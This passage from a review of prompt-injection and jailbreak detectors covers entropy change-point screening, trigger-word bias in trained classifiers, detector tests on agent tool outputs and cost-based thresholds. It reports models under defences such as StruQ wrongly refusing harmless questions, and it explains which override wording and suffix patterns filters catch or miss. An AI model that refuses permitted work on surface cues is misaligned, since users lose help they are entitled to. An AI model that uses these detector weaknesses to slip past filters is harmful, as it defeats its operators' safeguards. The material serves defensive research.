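| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

With equal numbers of attacks and legitimate prompts, a rule that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67, and whole-prompt perplexity did no better. Both methods that use position did clearly better. The change-point detector's F1 was up to 0.08 higher than the best window's, but the two were practically tied on Vicuna-7B. The detector's F1 also varied across the five test groups, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 on several models, so its smaller leads are uncertain.

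Matching attacks and legitimate prompts on average predictability may favour detectors that use position. Each attack in this benchmark is a plain request followed by a suffix. If the request is more predictable than the suffix, the suffix must be less predictable than a legitimate prompt with the same average. Legitimate prompts that mix predictable and unpredictable parts would be a harder test.

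Most of the improvement comes from the running total. On LLaMA-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that using a running total instead of single-token windows raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.82 with entropy and from 0.73 to 0.87 with surprisal. Surprisal worked better, but they used entropy for the main detector because it allowed them to take the baseline from the system prompt.

The detector also located attacks better than the windowed methods did. Of the LLaMA-2-7B prompts it flagged, 79.6% were attacks in which the alarm came inside the suffix, and the other 20.4% were legitimate prompts. With windows, only 17% to 46% of flagged prompts were attacks with alarms entirely inside the suffix, and 34% to 45% were legitimate. Many of the windowed alarms came from windows that straddled the start of the suffix. These figures describe the position of the alarm, which is easier to get right than the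 exact start of the suffix.

Together with the F1 of 0.82, they imply that the detector caught about 85% of attacks and flagged about 22% of legitimate prompts. The legitimate prompts were deliberately difficult, so the false-positive rate on everyday traffic could be much lower. But operators who expect many unusual prompts could not simply block everything the detector flags.

### Stranger legitimate text and unfamiliar attacks

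Alshaalan and Rodrigues made the task harder by picking legitimate prompts with two or three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks. The change-point detector's average F1 over the six models stayed at about 0.82, while the best windowed filter's fell from 0.77 to 0.74. One possible reason is that a prompt can have high perplexity without high entropy. When a model confidently predicts the wrong word, its entropy is low but the actual word's surprisal is high, which affects only the windowed filter.

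However, they refitted the thresholds for each level of difficulty, so the experiment does not measure how well a threshold fitted to old traffic works when an operator's users suddenly start sending stranger text.

A smaller test on LLaMA-2-7B showed a larger contrast. When legitimate prompts had three times the perplexity of attacks, a filter with 15-token windows caught every attack but flagged 99% of legitimate prompts, while the change-point detector caught 84% of attacks and flagged 18% of legitimate prompts. The windowed filter's figures are partly due to setting its threshold to maximise F1. Its AUROC was only 0.67, and a filter that weak can get its highest F1 by flagging nearly everything. The test also left out questions in Swahili and Finnish because the way tokenisers split them produced extreme values, but a detector on a public chatbot would have to handle such questions.

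Alshaalan and Rodrigues also left out one of the five attack methods when setting the threshold, then tested the detector on that method. Average F1 fell to 0.47, slightly below the best window's 0.48. In variants of the test, average F1 was 0.49 with three attack methods and 0.45 with four. With a slack of −0.5, F1 was 0.49 to 0.53, although AUROC was still between 0.87 and 0.90.

Much of that fall comes from the mix of prompts. Each test contained only one family of attacks, typically 200 prompts, but apparently all the legitimate ones. A detector that still caught 85% of 200 attacks and flagged 22% of 1,012 legitimate prompts would have 170 correct detections and about 223 false positives, for an F1 of 0.57. The rest of the fall may mean that a threshold chosen on familiar attacks works less well on new ones. The high AUROC suggests that the detector still ranks most unfamiliar attacks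 above most legitimate prompts.

All the attacks were suffixes added to a user's message. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave attacks at the start of a message and instructions planted in retrieved documents to future work. The detector also needs the model's token probabilities, which companies do not always provide when they offer a model only through an online service.

### Screening for LLaMA Guard

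Like the patterns in SkillGate, the change-point detector can serve as a first stage. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this with two versions of LLaMA Guard, a Meta language model that judges whether a prompt is safe, as the second stage. Each LLaMA Guard check took about half a second on a powerful graphics processor, whereas the change-point detector reuses probabilities that the chatbot computes anyway. The test stream had 724 attacks and 16,573 legitimate prompts with high perplexity.

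| Set-up | Precision | Recall | F1 | Checks saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1 (2023) on every prompt | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | – |
| LLaMA Guard 1 after change-point detector | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| LLaMA Guard 2 (2024) on every prompt | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | – |
| LLaMA Guard 2 after change-point detector | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 33.8% |

The first screen can only remove flags, so it cannot increase the number of attacks detected. For LLaMA Guard 1, the rounded figures imply roughly 20 more missed attacks and 45 fewer false positives. The best windowed filters avoided 18.2% and 13.5% of the checks at about the same F1, while filtering by whole-prompt perplexity avoided almost none.

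Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the thresholds that saved the most checks without lowering the rounded F1. The thresholds with the highest unrounded F1 saved 22.3% and 16.7% of checks. Even with the larger saving, the detector sent nearly 10,000 prompts to LLaMA Guard 1, including more than half of the legitimate ones, so it is a coarse screen. The savings would probably be larger on traffic with fewer high-perplexity prompts.

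### What if legitimate text changes register midway?

Many legitimate messages switch register, or style of language. A programmer asks a question in plain English and then pastes a stack trace, the list of function calls a program prints when it crashes. A student asks about a poem and quotes it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues did not test such prompts separately, so what follows is inferred from how the detectors work.

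A brief jump should do little harm. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) found that surprisal rises sharply at the start of sentences and paragraphs in ordinary text, though generally less when the model has the preceding text as context. If entropy behaves similarly, the running total should rise at these boundaries and soon return to zero.

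A longer rise is more of a problem. In Alshaalan and Rodrigues's illustrations for LLaMA-2-7B, the alarm threshold is 43.9. Suppose the baseline has a median of 2 and a spread of 1.5 (invented figures), and a user pastes a 40-character commit hash. The result depends on the tokeniser:

- With about three characters per token, the hash has 13 tokens. A model that recognises it as random has an entropy of 8.3 before each one, which gives a score of 4.2. The total rises by about 55 and sets off the alarm.
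- With one character per token, the hash has 40 tokens with an entropy of 2.8 and a score of about 0.5 each. The total rises by only about 21.

The rest of a stack trace may be less likely than the hash to be flagged by mistake. Its file paths and function names repeat, so entropy should drop after the first few lines and the total should keep returning to zero.

The result for a quoted poem again depends largely on whether the model has memorised it. If Gray's *Elegy* were new to the model and its entropy averaged half a spread above the baseline, the total would reach 43.9 after 88 tokens, or about two stanzas. If the model knew the poem, low entropies would push the total back to zero. A slack of 0.5 would cancel the rise for the unknown poem, but it also weakens detection: in the matched benchmark, it lowered F1 on both Vicuna models to about 0.7, below the best window's score.

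The detector compares every token with the system prompt, so it doesn't require a change within the message. A message in verse from the first word could also set it off. The estimated onset would then be near token 1, while an attack that follows a plain request should have a later onset. An operator could use that as a weak clue, but it wouldn't help with the student who asks a question before quoting the poem.

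The baseline may not stay valid in a long conversation. According to *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023), entropy as measured by neural language models can decline over a document, or rise and fall. If it declines, scores late in a conversation would tend to be negative, and a suffix there would need a larger rise to reach the threshold.

Comparing each stretch of text with its neighbours would avoid the need for a fixed baseline, but a pasted poem or stack trace also differs from its neighbours. The style-change detector in *Beyond Pattern Matching* works this way. It had a perfect result on artificial documents, where the injections included blatant features such as instructions in capitals, but caught none of the 30 paraphrased injections in a new set of 50 business documents. The paper also proposes looking for change points in perplexity, but does not test this.

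Using surprisal and entropy together might separate some of these cases. In a commit hash, both are high because the model spreads its prediction over many possible characters. In a gibberish suffix, surprisal can be high even where entropy is fairly low. Subtracting entropy from surprisal would therefore give a value near zero for the hash and a positive value for the suffix. However, an original metaphor would also get a positive value, because the poet chose a word to which the model gave a low probability. A fluent attack might not get a positive value at all.

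## Do trained detectors recognise attacks, or only text that looks like them?

Unlike a perplexity filter, a trained classifier learns from thousands of texts that people have labelled as attacks or as legitimate. It learns whatever features best separate the two sets, often wording or format, although it could in principle learn to recognise a text's purpose.

### How a classifier learns a shortcut

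Most trained detectors start from a small language model, such as Microsoft's DeBERTa, that has already learned general patterns of language. Some detectors read the protected model's internal activity instead, but the ones in this section read only text. Developers add an output that reduces each text to a number z, which they convert into an estimated probability of an attack:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

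Training adjusts the detector to lower its average loss over the labelled texts. The loss on each text is −log p if it is labelled an attack and −log(1 − p) if it is labelled legitimate, where p is the detector's estimated probability that the text is an attack. The loss therefore depends only on p and the label, not on why the text has that label.

Suppose the training data has 1,000 attacks, 300 of which contain the word "ignore", and 1,000 legitimate texts, 3 of which contain it. A classifier that gives every text a 0.5 probability of being an attack has an average loss of 0.69. A classifier that gives 0.99 to texts with "ignore" and 0.41 to the rest lowers the loss to 0.58 without learning anything about the purpose of a text. It would also give 0.99 to a programmer's question about whether it is safe to ignore a compiler warning. A test set drawn from the same collection would hardly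 reveal the problem, because it would contain very few such questions.

Shire and Kim inspected a simple classifier of this kind, which adds up a weight for each word and pair of words. The words with the highest weights included "disregard", "guidelines" and "hidden". The classifier rated a harmless request for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking as 85% likely to be an attack.

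Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, say that models learn such shortcuts when a surface feature carries much more information about the label than the writer's intention does. Taken literally, this can't happen if the labels follow intention, because intention then determines the label completely. It may be more accurate to say that models learn the shortcut because intention is hard to infer from text, while a surface feature is easy to find and predicts the training labels nearly as well.

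In one set of experiments, researchers changed one feature of a harmless prompt at a time. They inserted a word common in attacks, such as "override", and compared the result with a version containing an unrelated technical term of similar length. A single trigger word raised false refusals by up to 50%, while the unrelated term had no such effect.

The position of harmless text also affected whether it was rejected. In one test, a prompt containing two harmless exam questions was given to a version of Llama 3 trained with StruQ, a defence that teaches models to reject injected instructions. The model refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second, compared with 0.5% and 4% without the defence. Injected instructions often come late in the training examples, so the model seems to have learned to reject text near the end of a prompt. StruQ trains the chatbot itself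 rather than a separate detector, but it uses similar labelled examples.

### NotInject

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built NotInject, a test for trigger-word bias. They ranked words by frequency in a set of attacks and in a set of ordinary prompts, and looked for words that ranked much higher in the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three, and people checked them.

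The table shows results for the detectors tested in 2024, two general language models used as detectors, and Li and Liu's own detector. They first called it InjecGuard, then renamed it PIGuard in the published version (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *PIGuard*).

| Detector | NotInject sentences passed | Ordinary prompts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 (Meta) | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
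| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 5.6% | 34.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 76.4% | 61.0% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Only ProtectAI v2 fits Li and Liu's description of the open-source detectors as close to random guessing. Random guessing would pass half of the sentences with trigger words, and the other three detectors passed almost none. Those three also flagged about two-thirds or more of the ordinary prompts, so trigger words can't be the whole explanation. Liu later found that the Fmops detector flagged two of five plain sentences, including "The weather is nice today." ProtectAI v2 is a better example of trigger-word bias, since it passed 86.2% of ordinary prompts but only 56.6% of the sentences with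 trigger words.

A high score on NotInject alone means little, because a detector that never flags anything would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 scored close to 100% but caught only 28.3% of the attacks. It is designed to find harmful content, which many injections lack.

### How PIGuard's training reduces the bias

To find PIGuard's shortcuts, Li and Liu gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, after an initial round of training. A single token can hardly be an attack, so any token that PIGuard flagged had probably become a trigger. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing one to three of these tokens, added the sentences to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch.

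| Training data | NotInject sentences passed | Ordinary prompts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| The same, plus 435 examples in rarer formats | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| The same, plus 1,000 harmless sentences with trigger tokens | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The 435 added examples were injections in formats such as spreadsheets and log files. They made up less than 1% of the training data but lowered the pass rate on NotInject sentences by 11 percentage points. A small number of one-sided examples can apparently create or strengthen a shortcut.

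Training from scratch mattered. When Li and Liu instead continued training the existing detector on the new sentences, it passed only 68.1% of NotInject. They also tried an established method for discouraging shortcuts. With it, the detector passed 86.7%, but the share of attacks it caught fell to 65.5%.

The improvement on NotInject probably overstates the benefit for real users. Li and Liu did not train on NotInject, but the same language model wrote both the training and test sentences, with the same instructions and the same numbers of trigger words. The smaller improvement on ordinary prompts, from 81.4% to 85.7%, is better evidence that the method helps with text from other sources.

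*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. PIGuard flagged only 6% of the harmless requests, while Prompt Guard 1 flagged all of them. PIGuard also missed about half of the harmful requests, but it is designed to detect injections, and these requests were plainly worded and contained none. Across the filters in the study, false positives often involved sensitive words in historical or medical contexts. One was a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology had evolved.

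### More trigger words, more false alarms

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) retested newer detectors on NotInject and grouped the false positives by number of trigger words. Each column covers 113 harmless sentences.

| Detector | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 2 (1.77%) | 6 (5.31%) | 12 (10.62%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 |
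| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chance is unlikely to produce an increase as large as Granite's. The other increases are only a few sentences each, though no detector flagged fewer sentences as the number of trigger words rose. The three groups contain different sentences, so they may differ in more than the number of trigger words.

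These rates are much lower than those of 2024, but these detectors are meant to detect harmful content rather than injections, so words common in injections should affect them less. They can still be sensitive to words associated with harm. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts such as a question about how to kill a mosquito, LLaDA-Guard flagged about 12% and WildGuard 23%.

LLaDA-Guard is Lek and colleagues' own detector, and they designed it to avoid shortcuts. Most detectors predict a label from the text. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them under each label:

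score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

A reconstruction score depends on many tokens, so a single suspicious word should influence it less. The reconstruction detector flagged nothing on NotInject, which is consistent with this, but ShieldGemma also flagged nothing and uses the usual approach. Lek and colleagues compared the two scoring methods in the same model and found that reconstruction raised the average F1 from 0.79 to 0.86. They used other datasets, so their comparison doesn't show that reconstruction removes trigger-word bias.

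### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool outputs

In October 2026, Liu tested whether detectors that score well on benchmarks also perform well in an AI agent, where they screen the output of every tool. To collect harmless outputs, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task in two simulated environments, without a language model. This produced 339 outputs from AgentDojo, which covers tasks such as banking and travel, and 1,533 from τ-bench, which covers customer service for a shop and an airline. The study also used BIPIA, whose injections sit in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

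The table shows eight of the fifteen detectors and both judges, which are general language models that Liu prompted to look for injections. The false-positive rates use each system's default threshold. The detection rates use a stricter threshold that flags only 1% of the harmless texts in the same benchmark, because an agent reads far more harmless outputs than injected ones.

| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
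|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 1 (2024) | 31.9% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron (2026) | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor (2026) | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
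| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | – | 4.4% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | – | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. The AgentDojo figure rises to 73.1% at PIGuard's default threshold, but PIGuard also gives very high scores to harmless outputs, such as 1.00 for the message confirming a new password. A threshold high enough to let through nearly all of those outputs also lets through nearly all of the injections.

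A single false positive can stop an agent's whole task if it blocks an output the agent needs. The AgentDojo tasks averaged about 3.5 outputs each, so PIGuard, with a false-positive rate of 29.5%, would have interrupted 59.8% of them. Wolf Defender would have interrupted 3.1% and Horizon-Labs none. Horizon-Labs was tested on only 339 outputs, however, so its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 1%.

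Liu compared the benchmarks using Kendall's τ, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For false positives, the value was 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. For detection, it was 0.28 between those two benchmarks and 0.01 between AgentDojo and BIPIA. An operator can therefore learn something about a detector's false positives from tests on a similar agent, but has less reason to trust a detection rate from another benchmark.

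Results on ordinary prose also did not predict false positives on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, which are mostly records and short confirmations that look very different from prose.

### Markup and field names

Liu found that much of the difference came from formatting. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of passages from README files, the introductory pages of software projects. Many of the flagged passages were full of HTML tables, badges and links. Removing this markup lowered PIGuard's rate to 5.6% and ProtectAI v2's from 9.8% to 4.2%.

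Tool outputs label each piece of data with a field name. When Liu removed these field names from a set of AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate hardly changed. Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source, and marking τ-bench outputs as "tool_result" instead of "other" cut its false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

These improvements are easy to make, but they don't make a poorly matched detector reliable. Even without field names, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo injections at a false-positive rate of 1%.

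### What the training data explains

PIGuard's training data helps explain its strong result on BIPIA. Liu searched the data for copies of the benchmark and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the benchmark's training half. The data contained none of the attacks in the test half, which Liu used for the main results. PIGuard therefore had not memorised the test attacks, but it had been trained on the same kinds of attack in the same kinds of document.

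A comparison within τ-bench separates familiarity with an attack's wording from familiarity with its setting. Liu planted 62 attacks from another collection, InjecAgent, in product names. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of them, but as short prompts rather than as part of a tool's output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing a familiar attack and 55.8% of those containing an unfamiliar one. Having seen the wording before apparently gave it no advantage in a new setting, but with only nine unfamiliar attacks, the comparison could have missed a modest advantage.

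By contrast, Liu found none of the test attacks in the public datasets of agent injections that the Horizon-Labs detector's developers used. Those datasets did include instructions planted in documents and tool responses, and the detector ranked first on both agent benchmarks. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs.

Whether a detector was trained on agent-style inputs is probably an important part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Sheltron's developers also trained it on such inputs, and it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo injections. Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4%, although its documentation mentions no such training. Liu searched only for exact copies, so the search could have missed paraphrased attacks in the training data.

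The results are also a limited guide to real use. Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same harmless texts used for the test, which favours the detectors. The attacks were fixed, and an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would probably succeed more often. Real web pages and documents are messier than the simulated outputs.

### Can a general language model judge better?

The fifteen detectors normally receive only a tool's output, so they can't tell whether an instruction in it matches what the user wanted. Liu's two judges also received the user's request, and were prompted to answer whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

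The judges did moderately well without any special training, catching 54% to 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks. The Llama judge can't have memorised AgentDojo, because its training data ends six months before that benchmark appeared. It caught 55.3% of injections there, but that figure is uncertain (95% interval 26.6% to 75.2%) because the threshold depended largely on a few harmless outputs with high scores.

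The best specialised detectors still did better, and they are much smaller and cheaper to run. Giving a small detector the user's request as well did not help either. When Liu tried this with Sheltron, the detector's false-positive rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%, though its developers do not document this use.

The judges and most detectors struggled with injections that ask for something harmless and unrelated to the user's task. PIGuard caught 93% of these in BIPIA, which it had been trained on. Prompt Guard 1 came next with 39%, and no other system that Liu compared on these attacks caught more than 20%. The judges were instructed to look for unrequested actions but not to flag ordinary requests between people, which may have contributed to their poor results, though Liu did not test other instructions.

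### Do hard negatives help?

Hard negatives, such as PIGuard's 1,000 extra sentences, are meant to break the link between a surface feature and the "attack" label. In the imaginary collection above, adding 297 legitimate texts that contain "ignore" would make the word appear in as many legitimate texts as attacks, so it would no longer be good evidence of an attack.

To test how far the benefit extends, Shire and Kim trained two detectors with and without 419 harmless prompts containing security-related language. They then tested the detectors on difficult legitimate prompts, including 600 that people had written to resemble attacks and 872 from public collections. The table shows the average false-positive rates over five training runs.

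| Detector | Specially written prompts, before | After | Public prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The hard negatives almost eliminated false positives on the specially written prompts, which resembled the hard negatives. They barely changed DeBERTa's false positive rate on public prompts. DistilBERT's rate on those prompts fell by about seven percentage points, but the result varied too much between runs to establish an improvement. Varying the number of hard negatives between 100 and 419 had no consistent effect on false positives on the public prompts.

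Part of the remaining problem was prompt structure. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of public prompts with phrasing such as "act as a…" or "imagine you are…", compared with 24.7% of the others. Hard negatives from the same public collections might reduce this, but Shire and Kim did not try them.

Training on hard negatives can also replace one shortcut with another. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes a model trained on security documentation labelled as safe. The model followed harmless instructions to "override" a timeout setting, but refused guidance on how to "bypass" certificate checks during software development. It seems to have learned to react to a trigger word when security terms appear nearby.

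WildJailbreak, a dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), addresses the form of a prompt as well as its vocabulary. It contains plain harmful requests that a language model has rewritten using jailbreak tactics, along with harmless prompts written in the form of jailbreaks. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 role-play prompts in a training set are jailbreaks. A role-play prompt in that set then has a 90% chance of being an attack. Adding 800 harmless role-play prompts lowers this to 50%, so the classifier has to use other features, ideally what the prompt asks for.

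The dataset was made mainly for training chatbots, so success at that would not show how much it helps detectors. Using it also means labelling prompts by content, so a detector trained on it should let through a jailbreak that asks only for a pancake recipe.

### Prompt Guard 2

Meta took a different approach when it replaced Prompt Guard 1, which flagged many harmless prompts in the tests above. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), that detector looked for both jailbreaks and instructions embedded in third-party data. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta's documentation for the 2025 version, says the category for embedded instructions proved too broad to be useful.

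Prompt Guard 2 instead looks for explicit attempts to override a model's earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to succeed. It should therefore flag the pancake jailbreak if the prompt tells the model to disregard its rules. An injection that adds a task without mentioning earlier instructions may fall outside this definition.

Meta also changed the training loss. The detector gives each text two numbers, a legitimate score b and an attack score m. Its estimated probability of an attack depends only on the difference between them:

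p = exp(m) / (exp(b) + exp(m))

The usual loss keeps rewarding a larger difference even after the detector has classified a text correctly. Meta added a penalty based on a quantity called energy, which in its standard form is

E = −log [exp(b) + exp(m)]

The penalty applies to legitimate training texts with a large negative energy. The table shows how this differs from the usual loss.

| Legitimate score b | Attack score m | Probability of attack | Energy |
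|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0.018 | −2.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.018 | −6.0 |
| 10 | −2 | 0.000006 | −10.0 |

For a legitimate text, the usual loss is the same for the first two rows and lower for the third. The energy penalty is lowest for the first row, so it discourages very high legitimate scores. Training then rewards the detector less for learning the peculiarities of its legitimate training texts, which an unfamiliar poem or log may not share. The detector can still become confident that a text is legitimate by lowering the attack score.

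At a 1% false positive rate, Prompt Guard 1 detected 21.2% of the English jailbreaks in Meta's private benchmark. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 detected 97.5%, and a smaller version detected 88.7%. AUROC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998 with the larger version, so nearly all of the improvement was at strict thresholds.

Meta credits the new loss for this improvement. That is plausible, but the company also expanded the training data, narrowed the definition of an attack and changed how the detector splits text into tokens. Without a test that changes only the loss, it is hard to know how much each change contributed.

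Liu's results also show fewer false positives. The rate on harmless AgentDojo outputs fell from 31.9% for Prompt Guard 1 to 0.6% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, while detection at the strict threshold rose from 9.5% to 69.4%. On BIPIA, however, detection fell from 36.0% to 10.4%. The narrower definition is a likely reason, because many of BIPIA's attacks add or change a task without openly overriding anything.

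Shire and Kim found a similar trade-off. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15.2% of their difficult legitimate prompts, while the DeBERTa detector they had trained without hard negatives flagged 38.3%. But Prompt Guard 2 caught only 36.9% of the attacks in their main test, which included attempts to extract protected information or mislead the model with false context.

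## How many false alarms does it cost to catch more attacks?

When an operator lowers a detector's threshold, the detector still flags everything it flagged before, plus some inputs that used to pass. It may catch more attacks, but will usually raise more false alarms too. The table shows three settings of an imaginary detector that screens a million prompts, 1,000 of them attacks.

| Setting | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False positives | Extra false positives per extra attack caught |
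|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 1.4 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 45 |
| Loose | 97% | 5% | 970 | 49,950 | 571 |

The middle setting raises about 11 false alarms for each attack it catches. But moving there from the strict setting adds 45 false alarms for each of the 200 additional attacks caught. The number of false alarms per additional attack usually rises because the first attacks a detector catches are the ones that stand out most from legitimate text.

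A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false-positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under the curve. The curve runs from the threshold that flags nothing to the one that flags everything. Flagging at random gives a straight diagonal line between those two points, so a useful detector's curve must lie above that line.

*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three existing detectors on 1,805 harmless prompts and six families of jailbreaks. The detectors protected Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024. Running them on encrypted text changed only 0.3% of their decisions.

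| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11.0% |
| JBShield | 23.0% | 0.06% (1 prompt) | 11.0% |
| GradSafe | 37.7% | 0.17% (3 prompts) | 10.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 61.3% | 1.83% (33 prompts) | 7.1% |

At these rates, an operator with a million prompts and 1,000 attacks would catch about 236 more attacks by replacing GradSafe with Llama Guard, but would also flag about 16,600 more legitimate prompts, or about 70 for each extra attack caught. This ratio is rough because GradSafe flagged only three harmless prompts in the test.

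Most of the attacks would have failed anyway. Llama Guard would reduce the number that succeed from 110 to 71, and would raise about 470 false alarms for each successful attack it prevents. JBShield caught nearly a quarter of the attacks, but apparently none that would have succeeded.

Biswas found a different pattern with two widely used prompt-injection detectors. The attacks they missed succeeded about as often (39% to 44% of the time) as the attacks they caught (37% to 46%). This difference may be because Llama-3 already refuses the blatant jailbreaks that detectors recognise most easily, while an injection need not ask for anything a model would refuse. In either case, how useful it is to catch an attack depends on how the model would have responded to it.

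### When is it worth flagging an input?

Suppose that an input has a probability p of being an attack. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F, where C_F is the cost of a false alarm. Passing it has an expected cost of p × C_M, where C_M is the cost of a missed attack. If correct decisions cost nothing, the operator should flag the input when p × C_M is greater than (1 − p) × C_F, which rearranges to

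p / (1 − p) > C_F / C_M

The left side is the odds that the input is an attack. If a missed attack is as bad as 100 false alarms, the operator should flag anything with odds above 1 to 100, or a probability above about 1%. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the general form of this rule and points out that it can be best to treat an input as the less likely of the two kinds. A threshold of 0.5, the default for many trained detectors, is right only if the two errors are equally bad and the score is an accurate probability.

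We can also use the rule to choose a setting for the imaginary detector. The figures below give the total harm from its errors, with the harm of one false alarm as the unit.

| Cost of a missed attack | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 false alarms | 6,999 | 11,990 | 50,550 |
| 100 false alarms | 30,999 | 19,990 | 52,950 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 300,999 | 109,990 | 79,950 |

The strict setting is best in the first row, the middle one in the second and the loose one in the third. An operator should keep lowering the threshold as long as each extra attack caught adds fewer false alarms than the operator would accept to avoid a missed attack. If a missed attack is as bad as 100 false alarms, the operator should move from the strict setting to the middle one, which adds 45 false alarms per extra attack caught, but not on to the loose one, which adds 571.

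The harm from a missed attack or a false alarm can vary from one input to the next. In an example from Elkan, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves the payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. Similarly, an agent that can transfer money needs a lower threshold than a chatbot that suggests recipes, even if both use the same detector.

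How much harm a false alarm does depends largely on what happens after a flag. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* lists interrupted work, lost trust in the safeguard and extra operating costs as consequences. In an agent, a false alarm can stop a whole task, and Liu calculated that ProtectAI v2 would stop 69.1% of the tasks in AgentDojo. If a flag only sends the input to a second, more careful check, a false alarm does far less harm and the threshold for the first check can be much lower.

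Security researchers faced the same choice with intrusion detectors, which look for break-ins to computer networks. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, calculate the expected cost per input as

cost = (1 − b) × f + C × b × (1 − d)

where b is the share of inputs that are attacks, f is the false-positive rate, d is the detection rate and C is the cost of a missed attack in false alarms. They set C to 500 and took b from a 1998 test with 43 intrusions in 660,000 network sessions. Of the five settings of one detector, the best was the loosest, which caught 72% of intrusions with a false-positive rate of 0.015%.

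The same detector would be useless if fewer than about one in 15 million sessions were intrusions, because ignoring every alarm would be cheaper, or if more than about one in 140 were, because treating every session as an intrusion would be cheaper. Ulvila and Gaffney reject the area under the ROC curve as a measure of a detector's value because it ignores costs and how common attacks are.

They also found that adding a second, weaker detector cut expected false alarms from about 0.009 to 0.005 per session. This assumes the detectors err independently, but two text detectors that both react to odd wording probably make many of the same mistakes.

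### Why most alarms can be false

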